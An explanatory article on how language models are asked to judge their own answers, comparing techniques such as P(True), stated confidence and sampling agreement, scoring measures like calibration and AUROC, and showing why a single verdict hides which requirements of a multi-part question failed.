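# Asking a language model "is this answer correct?": what a single verdict hides about multi-part questions

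## What does it mean for a model to check its own answer?

Self-evaluation means asking a language model to judge its own answer. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In the simplest form of self-evaluation, a user or another program gives the model the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. The model replies with yes, no, or a probability such as 80%. One reply that covers the whole answer is called a single verdict.

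People use self-evaluation to choose among several answers to the same question and to withhold doubtful ones. For example, *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical systems in which doubtful cases should go to a clinician. People also use self-evaluation to send only the answers with a bad verdict back for revision.

### One model, two passes

Given a text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for", after which "all" might get a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y to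 a question x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The probability a model assigns to an answer is the chance that it writes exactly those words. That differs from the chance that the answer is true, because a true answer with twenty possible wordings has its probability spread over all twenty.

Sampling can also make a model give different answers to the same question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

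To check an answer, the model makes a second pass over a new text containing the question, the proposed answer and a request to judge it, and predicts what follows in the usual way. One can let it write out a reply or compare the probabilities of two possible next words. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, compared "True" with "False", called the procedure self-evaluation, and took the probability of "True", or P(True), as the model's confidence. They noted that their models could not distinguish tokens they had written from tokens supplied by someone else. Chat models do receive markers of who wrote each turn. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, models trained to follow instructions are markedly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in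 the same answer presented as the user's.

Kalai and colleagues give a partial reason why a model that got an answer wrong might do better at judging it. To produce a valid answer, a model must implicitly decide whether each candidate is valid, so generation is in one sense the harder task. They prove that a model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate on the yes/no problem, less some correction terms that are often small. But the yes/no classifier in their proof is a cut-off on the probability that the model gives to a text, and half of its test cases are valid texts while the other half are errors picked at random. A prompted verdict works differently and has to judge the model's own mistakes, which Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to rate as more plausible. Experiments are therefore needed to show how good prompted verdicts are.

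### Parts of the question and parts of the reasoning

Many questions set several requirements, which are conditions that a correct answer must meet. Other papers call them "constraints", "criteria" or "claims". *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a test of models that grade answers, includes a question that asks for two sentences without the letter "e", in correct grammar and with real words. The sample answer ends with "A fox hops near a lone tree." It has two sentences and the grammar is fine, but three of its words contain an "e", so it meets two of the three requirements.

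In papers on mathematical reasoning, by contrast, the parts of an answer are usually the steps of a solution. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, treats a solution as a series of steps s₁, s₂, …, sₙ that lead to a final answer. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, instruct models to write one observation, calculation or deduction per paragraph, and treat each paragraph as a step.

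The steps in an answer don't correspond one to one with the requirements it has to meet. A school arithmetic problem may take nine steps but have only one requirement, the right number. The answer with the fox has three requirements and may have no written steps at all. One wrong step early on can make an answer fail every requirement. A model can also miss a requirement without taking a wrong step, because it never addressed that requirement, and a search for the first wrong step would then find nothing. So a result about steps is weak evidence about requirements until someone tests the requirements too.

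### Detection, location and repair

Detection means noticing that an answer is wrong, location means finding the error, and repair means correcting it. Li defines these as separate tasks for mathematics. In detection, the model gets a problem and a solution and predicts whether the solution is correct. A model that gives a single verdict attempts only this task. In location, the model gets a solution known to be wrong and names the step with the first error. In repair, it must produce a new solution with the right final answer.

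A model that does well at one of these tasks may do badly at another. Li tested three models, all long since replaced, on their own wrong solutions to school arithmetic problems. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of its 168 wrong solutions and repaired 45. Claude 3 Haiku flagged only 15 of 148 but repaired 43. It could repair more than it flagged because the repair test used a separate prompt, which asked the model to check its earlier solution and correct any errors. A model that works a problem again may reach the right number without having diagnosed the mistake.

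However, Li ran the detection test only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. A fair measure also has to include how the model judges correct solutions.

### Scoring a checker

As a made-up example, suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A checker, which may be the same model, gives each answer a confidence of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2, and any confidence above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "correct".

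| Confidence | Verdict | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | correct | 51 | 9 | 85% |
| 0.6 | correct | 13 | 7 | 65% |
| 0.2 | incorrect | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| All | | 70 | 30 | 70% |

The checker makes 16 false passes here (9 + 7), where it passes a wrong answer, and 6 false alarms, where it flags a right one. Its recall, the share of wrong answers it flags, is 47% (14 of 30). Its specificity, the share of right answers it passes, is 91% (64 of 70).

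Samanta and colleagues use recall and specificity in this sense, but *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) counts right answers, not wrong ones, as positives. Its specificity is therefore the recall defined above, and its sensitivity is the specificity defined above. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check how each paper defines these terms.

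The same paper warns against reading the share of approved answers as the share of right ones. This checker approves 80 answers when only 70 are right. If A is the model's true accuracy, then on average

share approved = specificity × A + (1 − recall) × (1 − A)

which here gives 0.914 × 0.7 + 0.533 × 0.3 = 0.80. Someone who has measured recall and specificity on a sample with human labels can run the formula backwards and recover the 70%. With these particular rates, the checker flatters any model whose true accuracy is below about 86% and marks down any model above that.

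Withholding the 20 flagged answers leaves 80, of which 64 are right, so accuracy among the remaining answers rises from 70% to 80%. Kadavath and colleagues measured the benefit of self-evaluation in this way, keeping only answers with a P(True) above 0.5. In the invented case, six of the withheld answers were correct.

A checker that labels every answer "correct" is right about all 70 correct answers, so its accuracy is 70%, compared with 78% for the checker in the table. Its specificity is 100%, but its recall is zero because it never flags a wrong answer. Its accuracy always equals that of the model being tested, so it would score 95% if 95 of the 100 answers were right.

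Real judges (models that grade answers, whether their own or another model's) can come close to this. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of model-written feedback on pupils' faulty Python programs. The judges mostly passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The study covers one task, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, but high overall accuracy can hide missed errors wherever wrong answers are rare.

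Macro-F1 is a measure that exposes it. For each class of answer, here "right" and "wrong", Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives the formula

F1 = 2 × (answers correctly put in the class) ÷ (answers put in the class + answers that belong in it)

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes. For the checker in the table, F1 is 128/150 = 0.85 on right answers and 28/50 = 0.56 on wrong ones, which makes a macro-F1 of 0.71. The checker that always says "correct" gets 0.82 and 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. *MCJudgeBench* reports macro-F1 for this reason. Its human annotators marked 555 of 653 requirements as met, and a judge that answered "yes" 653 times would reach 85% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.31 over the benchmark's three labels (yes, partial and no). The measure has its own faults. Opitz shows that it still shifts with the share of each class,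 and that a second formula goes by the same name and can differ from the first by as much as 0.5.

All of this ignores the difference between a confidence of 0.9 and one of 0.6. Calibration takes it into account: a checker is calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.9, 90% are right, and likewise for every other value. In the table the gaps between confidence and share right are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10. Expected calibration error, often just called calibration error, averages such gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

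0.60 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.06

Real confidences take many values, so researchers sort them into bins, and the result depends somewhat on how they choose the bins. A checker can get a perfect score of zero and still be useless. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but you can't use its confidence to tell which answers are wrong.

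The Brier score is harder to game. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, squares the difference between that number and the confidence, and averages over all answers, so lower is better. The checker in the table scores 0.168 and the constant 0.7 scores 0.21, so the Brier score, unlike calibration error, correctly rates the checker as better.

AUROC, the third common measure, measures whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The table gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,253 of them and ties in 634, so AUROC is (1,253 + 317)/2,100, or 0.75. If every answer had the same confidence,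 every pair would tie and AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank the answers. If every confidence in the table were divided by 1,000, AUROC would stay at 0.75, although the checker would then give even the answers it rates highest less than one chance in a thousand of being correct. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) warns that confidences can rank answers perfectly and still mislead anyone who reads them as probabilities.

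The right measure depends on how the verdict will be used. Someone who withholds every answer below a confidence of 0.8 needs calibration, so that a confidence of 0.8 means about an 80% chance of being correct. Someone choosing among several answers to the same question only needs the checker to rank them correctly. An AUROC computed across many different questions may not show this, because it can be high merely because the checker separates easy questions from hard ones. If the verdict triggers revisions, recall and specificity matter most, since a false pass leaves an error in place and a false alarm sends a correct answer back to be changed.

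## How is a model asked whether its answer is correct?

Suppose someone asks a model to name a woman who won the Nobel Prize in Physics before 1950, and it answers "Irène Joliot-Curie". She won the 1935 prize in chemistry, so the answer is wrong. Her mother, Marie Curie, would have been a correct answer. Researchers have several techniques for getting the model's verdict on its own answer, which differ in what text the model receives and what the software reads afterwards.

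### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues put the question and the answer into a fixed form that stops just before the verdict. For the Nobel question it looks like this:

```
Question: Name a woman who won the Nobel Prize in Physics before 1950.
Proposed answer: Irène Joliot-Curie
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as the continuation, so the model doesn't need to write anything. Judging an answer of any length becomes a choice between two labels, and the number of ways the answer could have been worded no longer matters.

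The probability a model assigns to the text of its answer can be a poor measure of confidence. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, tested Google's PaLM 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. When they scored answers by this probability, AUROC was 0.40, worse than guessing. Correcting for answer length raised it only to 0.50. When they instead asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score, AUROC was 0.74.

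Some prompts ask for the word "True" or "False" instead of a letter. A model's vocabulary usually contains each word several times, for instance in capitals or with a space in front, and the probability splits among these spellings. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, therefore pools them. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token, and a higher logit means a more probable token. If ℓ_v is the logit of token v, the pooled scores are

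ℓ_True = log Σ exp(ℓ_v), summing over the spellings of "True"

ℓ_False = log Σ exp(ℓ_v), summing over the spellings of "False"

and the confidence is

c = σ(ℓ_True − ℓ_False), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the logits in an invented example are 3.0 for "True", 2.5 for "True" with a space in front, 3.2 for "False" and 0.5 for "False" with a space in front. Then ℓ_True = log(20.09 + 12.18) = 3.474 and ℓ_False = log(24.53 + 1.65) = 3.265. The difference is 0.209, so c = 0.55. Comparing only the spellings without a space would give σ(3.0 − 3.2) = 0.45 and, with a cut-off at 0.5, the opposite verdict.

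The formula divides the probability of option A by the total for A and B, ignoring all other tokens. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) instead uses the probability of A directly. If a model gives 0.6 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.2 to unrelated tokens, its confidence is 0.75 by the formula but 0.6 by the direct method. Two papers that both report "P(True)" may therefore have measured slightly different things.

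Ren and colleagues couldn't run their method on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 because not every provider reveals token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) instead estimated the probability by asking the model the True/False question ten times and counting how often it replied "True". This estimate is coarse. If the real probability is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14, so the estimate will often be 0.6 or 0.8.

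The same reading works for other yes/no questions. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) asks the model whether the information given so far is enough to establish that the answer is the only correct one. In a conversation where clues arrive one at a time, a model may guess the right answer early, and the aim is a value that stays low until the clues rule out every other answer.

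### The experiments of 2022

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). These models are long obsolete, and most of the study used models trained only to predict text, without the later training that makes a chat assistant. The models produced answers for five tasks: trivia questions, supplying a missing word in a passage, arithmetic, school maths problems with written solutions, and short Python programs.

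Kadavath and colleagues first tested models on ready-made answers from multiple-choice tests, using one right and one wrong answer for each question. The largest model's P(True) was well calibrated on these, except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Models were worse at judging their own answers. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that such answers may lie close to the line between what the model accepts and rejects. In support of this, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

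When the prompt contained no examples from the task, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, but its values were poorly calibrated and tended to lie near 0.5. That prompt still contained six worked examples that the researchers had written by hand, and they say it was the first prompt they tried. With 20 examples from the task in the prompt, calibration became reasonably good, but AUROC improved much less. Someone also has to find out whether each of the 20 example answers is right.

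Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct substantially more often than answers overall, and the gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that the ability to verify was improving faster than the ability to answer. The Brier scores need careful interpretation, because the smallest models got nearly every program and maths problem wrong and could get an excellent score by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

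Another version of the prompt shows the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. After the question, the prompt lists "brainstormed ideas", for example Marie Curie, Lise Meitner, Marie Curie, Irène Joliot-Curie and Marie Curie. It then presents Irène Joliot-Curie as a possible answer and asks whether it is True or False. The list shows the model which other answers it gave and how often each one came up. This improved P(True) significantly on the three tasks with short answers. The gains were smaller on programs and maths solutions, perhaps because long answers are seldom alike enough for the list to reveal much. The method may therefore help less with questions that have several requirements, since many of them call for long answers.

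Later results for this variant are mixed. When Ren and colleagues added the other candidate answers to the prompt, AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.69 on PaLM 2 and rose from 0.48 to 0.51 on GPT-3, though both GPT-3 scores are close to guessing. They removed duplicates from their samples, so the model couldn't see how often each answer had come up, which may explain part of the difference.

### P(IK): a prediction before there is an answer

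P(True) concerns an answer that already exists. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), for "I know", which is the chance that the model would answer a question correctly, judged from the question alone. The model wrote 30 answers to each training question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". The researchers then trained an extra output on the model to predict the label.

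On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.86. After training on trivia alone, its AUROC on school maths problems was only 0.62. Adding three other kinds of task to the training, but not these problems, raised it to 0.75. P(IK) also depends on the text before the question. For a question about which state had founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, P(IK) was 18% without added text and 78% with a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame placed before it.

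A high P(IK) doesn't always indicate knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the counterexample of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks whole numbers in that range at random will be right about three quarters of the time.

P(IK) can help decide whether a model should look something up before answering. It can't replace P(True) as a check on the answer, because it depends only on the question. For the Nobel question, it has the same value whether the model then answers "Marie Curie" or "Irène Joliot-Curie".

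### Stated confidence

A model can also write down how confident it is. In one of their prompts, Tian and colleagues ask the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. Software then extracts the number from the reply. This works with any chat model. It was also worth trying in 2023 because training with human feedback, which helps turn a text predictor into an assistant, seemed to worsen the calibration of token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues had also noticed this, but on three multiple-choice tests they could largely correct it by dividing all logits by 2.5.

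Tian and colleagues tried several prompts. They asked the model for the number either together with the answer or in a second request. They also asked for several guesses with a number for each, and took the guess with the highest number as the answer. The table shows the calibration error (lower is better) of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA.

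| Technique | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), estimated by repeated sampling | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One guess, number requested afterwards | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| One guess and a number together | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses with a number each | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

Asking for four guesses improved calibration the most. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives. But their measure of how well the confidences rank the answers hardly changed on TriviaQA and SciQ, and it fell on TruthfulQA. They also let the model choose a phrase, from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", and converted the phrases into probabilities using a survey of 123 people. Asking for numbers worked as well as asking for phrases, or better.

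*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) examined the confidence scores that models of that period wrote. Most were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, much like the figures people give in conversation. The paper compared five prompts, and none was best in every case. On GPT-4, the most consistent improvement came from presenting the question with a "possible answer" in a separate chat session and asking how likely the answer was to be correct.

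These prompts have changed little since. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* gives the model the question and its own full response, and asks for a score from 0 to 100. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also tests a cross between stated confidence and P(True). The prompt makes the model begin its confidence with "0.", and the software then reads the probabilities P(d) of the ten digits that could come next:

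c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05), summing over d = 0, 1, …, 9

The added 0.05 puts each digit at the middle of its range. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the digit 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5, then c = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88. The most likely written reply would start with 0.9 whether the probability of the digit 9 was 0.6 or 0.99, so c can differ between answers that would get the same written number.

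### A verdict after written reasoning

With most of the prompts above, the model gives its verdict at once, but it can also work through the answer in writing first. *Variation in Verification* (2025) includes a mathematics prompt that requires the model to end its reasoning with a Yes or No on whether the answer is correct. Only that last line counts as the verdict. In one version, the model must first solve the problem itself and then compare results, so the check is partly a second attempt at the question.

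For the Nobel answer, the model might note in its reasoning that Joliot-Curie won her prize in chemistry, and then answer "No". A reader could then see which requirement the answer missed, although the verdict would still be only "No". Whether such written reasoning is reliable is a separate question, about self-critique.

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) describes a method that Yoon and colleagues proposed in 2025 for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Once the model has reasoned and answered, the software feeds the whole text back to it and asks it to express its confidence by choosing one of ten classes, the lowest being "Almost no chance" (0.0–0.1).

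Early evidence that reasoning first helps was weak. Tian and colleagues placed the reasoning at three different points in their prompts for GPT-3.5 and saw no noticeable improvement in calibration. In a test by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 reasoned step by step through school maths problems, got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was only 0.064, but a constant confidence can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Neither team had today's reasoning models, and Tian and colleagues tested mainly factual recall, so these results are limited evidence about current systems.

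Graded confidence is harder to get when the model reasons before giving its verdict. The reasoning has usually settled the verdict by the time the model writes Yes or No, so the probability of that last word tends to be close to 0 or 1. Running the whole check several times and taking the share of "Yes" verdicts gives a more graded value, but takes several times as much compute.

### Agreement among repeated answers

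The usual rival to these techniques needs no verification question at all. The software puts the original question to the model M times, with sampling so that the answers can differ, and counts how many match the answer under test:

C = (number of samples that match the answer) ÷ M

If five samples give Marie Curie three times and Irène Joliot-Curie and Lise Meitner once each, Marie Curie scores 0.6 and the others score 0.2 each. Many systems then return the most common answer, a method researchers call self-consistency. The idea is that a model repeats what it has learned well, while its guesses vary from sample to sample. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai would each score one third.

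The software must detect when two answers match. This is easy for numbers, but for free text Tian and colleagues had to ask another model whether two answers meant the same thing.

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among five samples from GPT-3.5 generally predicted correctness better than a single stated confidence number. AUROC on school maths problems rose from 0.55 to 0.93. The average over five kinds of task rose less, from 0.56 to 0.73, and on one set of common-sense questions it barely changed (0.60 to 0.61). Adding more samples helped less and less, while the computation required grew in proportion. The advantage looks smaller on newer models. With GPT-4.1 mini on 50 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement ranked answers only slightly better than stated confidence and P(True), a difference well within the margin of error.

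Stated confidence can also serve as a weight. Xiong and colleagues score an answer by adding up the stated confidences of the samples that give it and dividing by the total for all samples. If the three Marie Curie samples have a stated confidence of 0.9 each, the Joliot-Curie sample 0.6 and the Meitner sample 0.7, Marie Curie gets 2.7/4.0 = 0.68 and Joliot-Curie 0.6/4.0 = 0.15.

Agreement between samples can be low for a correct answer when a question has several correct answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions, each answered correctly in 18 of 20 samples. The first is about the active ingredient in Tylenol, and all 18 correct samples give acetaminophen, so agreement is 0.9. The second is about naming an over-the-counter headache drug. Six samples give acetaminophen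 and twelve give ibuprofen, so agreement for acetaminophen is only 0.3, although it is just as correct. Wang and colleagues then tested Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, on questions with one to six correct answers. The model's accuracy rose from 48% on questions with one correct answer to 62% on those with six, while average agreement fell from 51% to 36%. P(True) fell much less, from 79% to 75%, because it scores one answer at a time.

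Kadavath and colleagues ran into the same problem in 2022. They sampled 200 answers to each question and measured how much the answers varied. On programming tasks, this variation became a worse signal of correctness as the models grew, because the larger models wrote many different correct programs.

Agreement, the share of samples that give the same answer, is of limited use for questions with several requirements. For example, thousands of texts would satisfy a request for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". Twenty samples would probably be twenty different texts, each with an agreement of 0.05, whether or not it contained an "e".

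### One value for the whole answer

The techniques can produce very different numbers for the same questions. Llama-3.1-70B answered 48% of the single-answer questions correctly, and its average P(True) was 79%. Its average stated confidence was 95% when it gave the number along with the answer, but 64% when Wang and colleagues asked for the number in a separate query afterwards.

These methods all return one value for the whole answer. Even Xiong and colleagues, whose prompt asks for a confidence in every step of the reasoning, multiply these into a single figure. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60, the same as nine steps at 1.00 and one at 0.60.

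A P(True) of 0.1, a stated confidence of 10% or a plain "No" would be a good verdict on "Irène Joliot-Curie", whose prize was in the wrong field. Any of these would be just as good for "Maria Goeppert Mayer", who won the physics prize but in the wrong year, 1963, so the verdict doesn't show which part of the answer is wrong.

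## What does one verdict leave out when a question has several requirements?

In MCJudgeBench, the test by Lee and colleagues, the answer with the fox has the right number of sentences and good grammar but uses the letter "e", which it was supposed to avoid. A perfect checker would call it "incorrect" and would give the same verdict on two ungrammatical sentences without an "e". Anyone correcting the answer would still have to find out that its first sentence, "Sunlight glows on a still pond", can stay and that three words in the second must go.

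Balepur, Huang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Mastering the ABCDs of Complex Questions* that the self-evaluation methods of the time judged an answer only against the question as a whole. In their example, ChatGPT had to name the author of a novel with a flying saucer and two named characters, and it answered "Philip K. Dick". He did write a novel with a flying saucer, but neither character appears in it. Balepur and colleagues proposed checking such an answer claim by claim.

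### Counting the ways to fail

Better models would not remove this limit, because it follows from what "correct" means. Suppose a question sets m requirements, and let rᵢ be 1 if the answer meets requirement i and 0 if it doesn't. Then

correct = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_m

which is 1 only if every factor is 1. The factors can take 2^m patterns of ones and zeros. One of these patterns makes the answer correct, and the other 2^m − 1 make it incorrect. With three requirements there are seven ways to fail: three that miss one requirement, three that miss two, and one that misses all of them. With five requirements there are 31, and with ten there are 1,023.

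A true "correct" is therefore much more informative than a true "incorrect". It means that the answer meets every requirement, whereas "incorrect" means only that the answer fails at least one, without identifying which or how many.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same asymmetry in experiments. A physicist needs several hypotheses together to predict a result. If the prediction fails, at least one of them is wrong, but *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies, 1995) quotes Duhem as saying that the experiment "does not designate which one should be changed". Duhem believed that physicists could never test a hypothesis by itself. A question's requirements are usually easier to separate. For example, one can count an answer's sentences without checking their grammar.

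### Five requirements, each met nine times in ten

Suppose someone asks a model for a hotel that is near the station, has parking, takes dogs, has a lift and costs less than €120. Suppose also that the suggested hotel meets each requirement with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. These numbers are plausible. MCJudgeBench has an average of 4.63 requirements per question, and its annotators found that the answers clearly failed 65 of 653 requirements, or 10%.

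The hotel meets all five requirements with a probability of 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so 41% of such answers are wrong. If a perfect checker says "incorrect", the chance that the hotel doesn't take dogs is

P(no dogs | incorrect) = P(no dogs) / P(incorrect) = 0.1 / 0.41 = 0.24

The numerator is 0.1 because an answer is always incorrect if its hotel refuses dogs. Each of the other four requirements also has a 24% chance of having been missed. So even when the verdict of "incorrect" is certainly true, each requirement is still about three times as likely to be met as not. Most wrong answers (80%) miss only one requirement, while 18% miss two and 2% miss more.

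Information theory can express the loss in a single number. One bit is the information in the reply to a yes/no question when both replies are equally likely. If "yes" has probability p, the reply carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. For one requirement H(0.9) is 0.47, so a full report on all five carries 5 × 0.47 = 2.34 bits. The single verdict carries H(0.59) = 0.98 bits, or 42% of that. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of requirements, again with a probability of 0.9 for each.

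| Requirements | Ways to fail | Answers fully right | Chance that a given requirement failed, after "incorrect" | Bits in the verdict | Bits in the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 100% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 7 | 73% | 37% | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 31 | 59% | 24% | 0.98 | 2.34 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 35% | 15% | 0.93 | 4.69 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 12% | 11% | 0.53 | 9.38 |

A yes/no verdict carries at most one bit of information, while a full report on which requirements were met carries more with each added requirement. With 20 requirements, nearly every answer is wrong, so a verdict of "incorrect" raises the chance that a given requirement failed only from 10% to 11%.

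These averages cover both verdicts, and the shortfall comes entirely from "incorrect". With five requirements, an accurate "incorrect" verdict raises the uncertainty about which requirements failed from 2.34 bits to 3.34 bits. Before the check, there was a 59% chance that all five requirements were met. The verdict rules that out, and the most likely remaining patterns have a probability of only 16% each.

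Real checkers also make mistakes. Suppose a checker flags 75% of the wrong answers and passes 75% of the right ones. It then flags 0.75 × 0.41 + 0.25 × 0.59 = 45% of all answers. The chance that a flagged hotel refuses dogs is

0.75 × 0.1 / 0.455 = 0.165

so the flag has raised it from 10% to only 16.5%. The verdict now carries 0.18 bits of the 2.34.

The last calculation assumes that the checker catches every kind of wrong answer equally often, and real checkers may not. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, argue that asking whether a long piece of work by an AI agent is correct combines several questions, and that models often judge by whichever one stands out most in the prompt. If so, a verdict might depend mostly on the price of the hotel and hardly at all on the dogs, and the user couldn't tell from the verdict.

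### One confidence, different doubts

A confidence score gives more detail than a yes or no, but it also leaves out which requirements are in doubt. Suppose a model has good grounds to be certain about a hotel's location, parking, lift and price, but gives only a 59% chance that it takes dogs. A calibrated confidence in the whole answer is then 59%. If the requirements are independent, it is also about 59% when each of the five has a 90% chance of being met, or when two have a 77% chance and the other three are certain.

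The user should act differently in these two cases. If only the requirement about dogs is in doubt, one phone call settles whether the hotel is suitable. If all five requirements are slightly doubtful, a favourable answer to the same call raises the confidence only to 0.9⁴ = 0.66. The user would have to ask about everything, or might do better to look for a hotel with a more complete website. The user can't tell which plan to choose from a single confidence of 0.59, even if it is well calibrated.

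### Do requirements fail independently?

The figures above multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested this method on writing tasks with up to ten instructions, all of which an ordinary program could check. For five instructions, the product of the separate success rates came within 0.04 of the share of answers that followed all five, on average across the models. But that worked only when the success rates came from prompts that also contained five instructions. With rates from single-instruction prompts, the prediction was off by 0.21. Models follow an instruction less reliably when the prompt contains others, so the 0.9 above has to be the success rate in the full prompt. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

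Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, reached a similar result with 15 newer models and up to 12 requirements. She measured how often requirements fail together, using a coefficient that is 0 when failures are unrelated and 1 when requirements always fail together. The average over 601 pairs was 0.067. With eight requirements, the models met a given requirement 41% of the time and all eight only 6% of the time. Answers with at least one failure therefore still met about three of the eight on average, but a single verdict would mark them all the same as an answer that met none.

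Vasileva removed combinations that no answer could satisfy, and Harada and colleagues also used only compatible instructions. Real prompts aren't screened this way, so Anand and Chattaraj (2026) combined instructions at random in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*. In one case, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions. Its answer met four of them by using valid JSON (a strict format for exchanging data between programs), keeping to the word limit, mentioning a year and including the word "therefore". It failed the other four because it was in JSON. Those asked for a summary line, a short title, a section heading and lower-case text.

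A separate verdict on each instruction would show four failures here and a pass for JSON, the choice that caused them. Repairing the answer means giving up a requirement that it met. Anand and Chattaraj list JSON and such a heading among 15 pairs of instructions that are logically impossible to satisfy together. Every possible answer to this prompt would therefore be incorrect, and a single verdict would not show that the fault lies in the question. They also estimate that, among the 216 pairs that an answer can satisfy, about 12% fail more often than the separate rates predict. That figure is rough, as it lies just outside their 95% interval for it (4.6% to 11.6%).

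Suppose again that each of five requirements fails 10% of the time. Even if the failures aren't independent, the chance that a given requirement failed when the verdict is "incorrect" is between 20% and 100%. It is 100% if all five always fail together, in which case 10% of answers are wrong. It is 0.1/0.5 = 20% if no two ever fail together, in which case 50% of answers are wrong. Independence gives 24%, so the example assumes nearly the worst case. Vasileva's low coefficients suggest that lists of compatible requirements are often close to it too.

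Sometimes one requirement depends on another. A question in MCJudgeBench asks for the age rating of a violent video game, followed by an explanation of at most 50 characters in an unemotional tone. The answer is just "R-rated". The annotators accepted the rating but marked three requirements as failed: giving an explanation, keeping it short enough and using a neutral tone. All three failures come from one omission, and adding a short, neutral explanation would fix them. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns that a score built from such criteria penalizes one early error several times.

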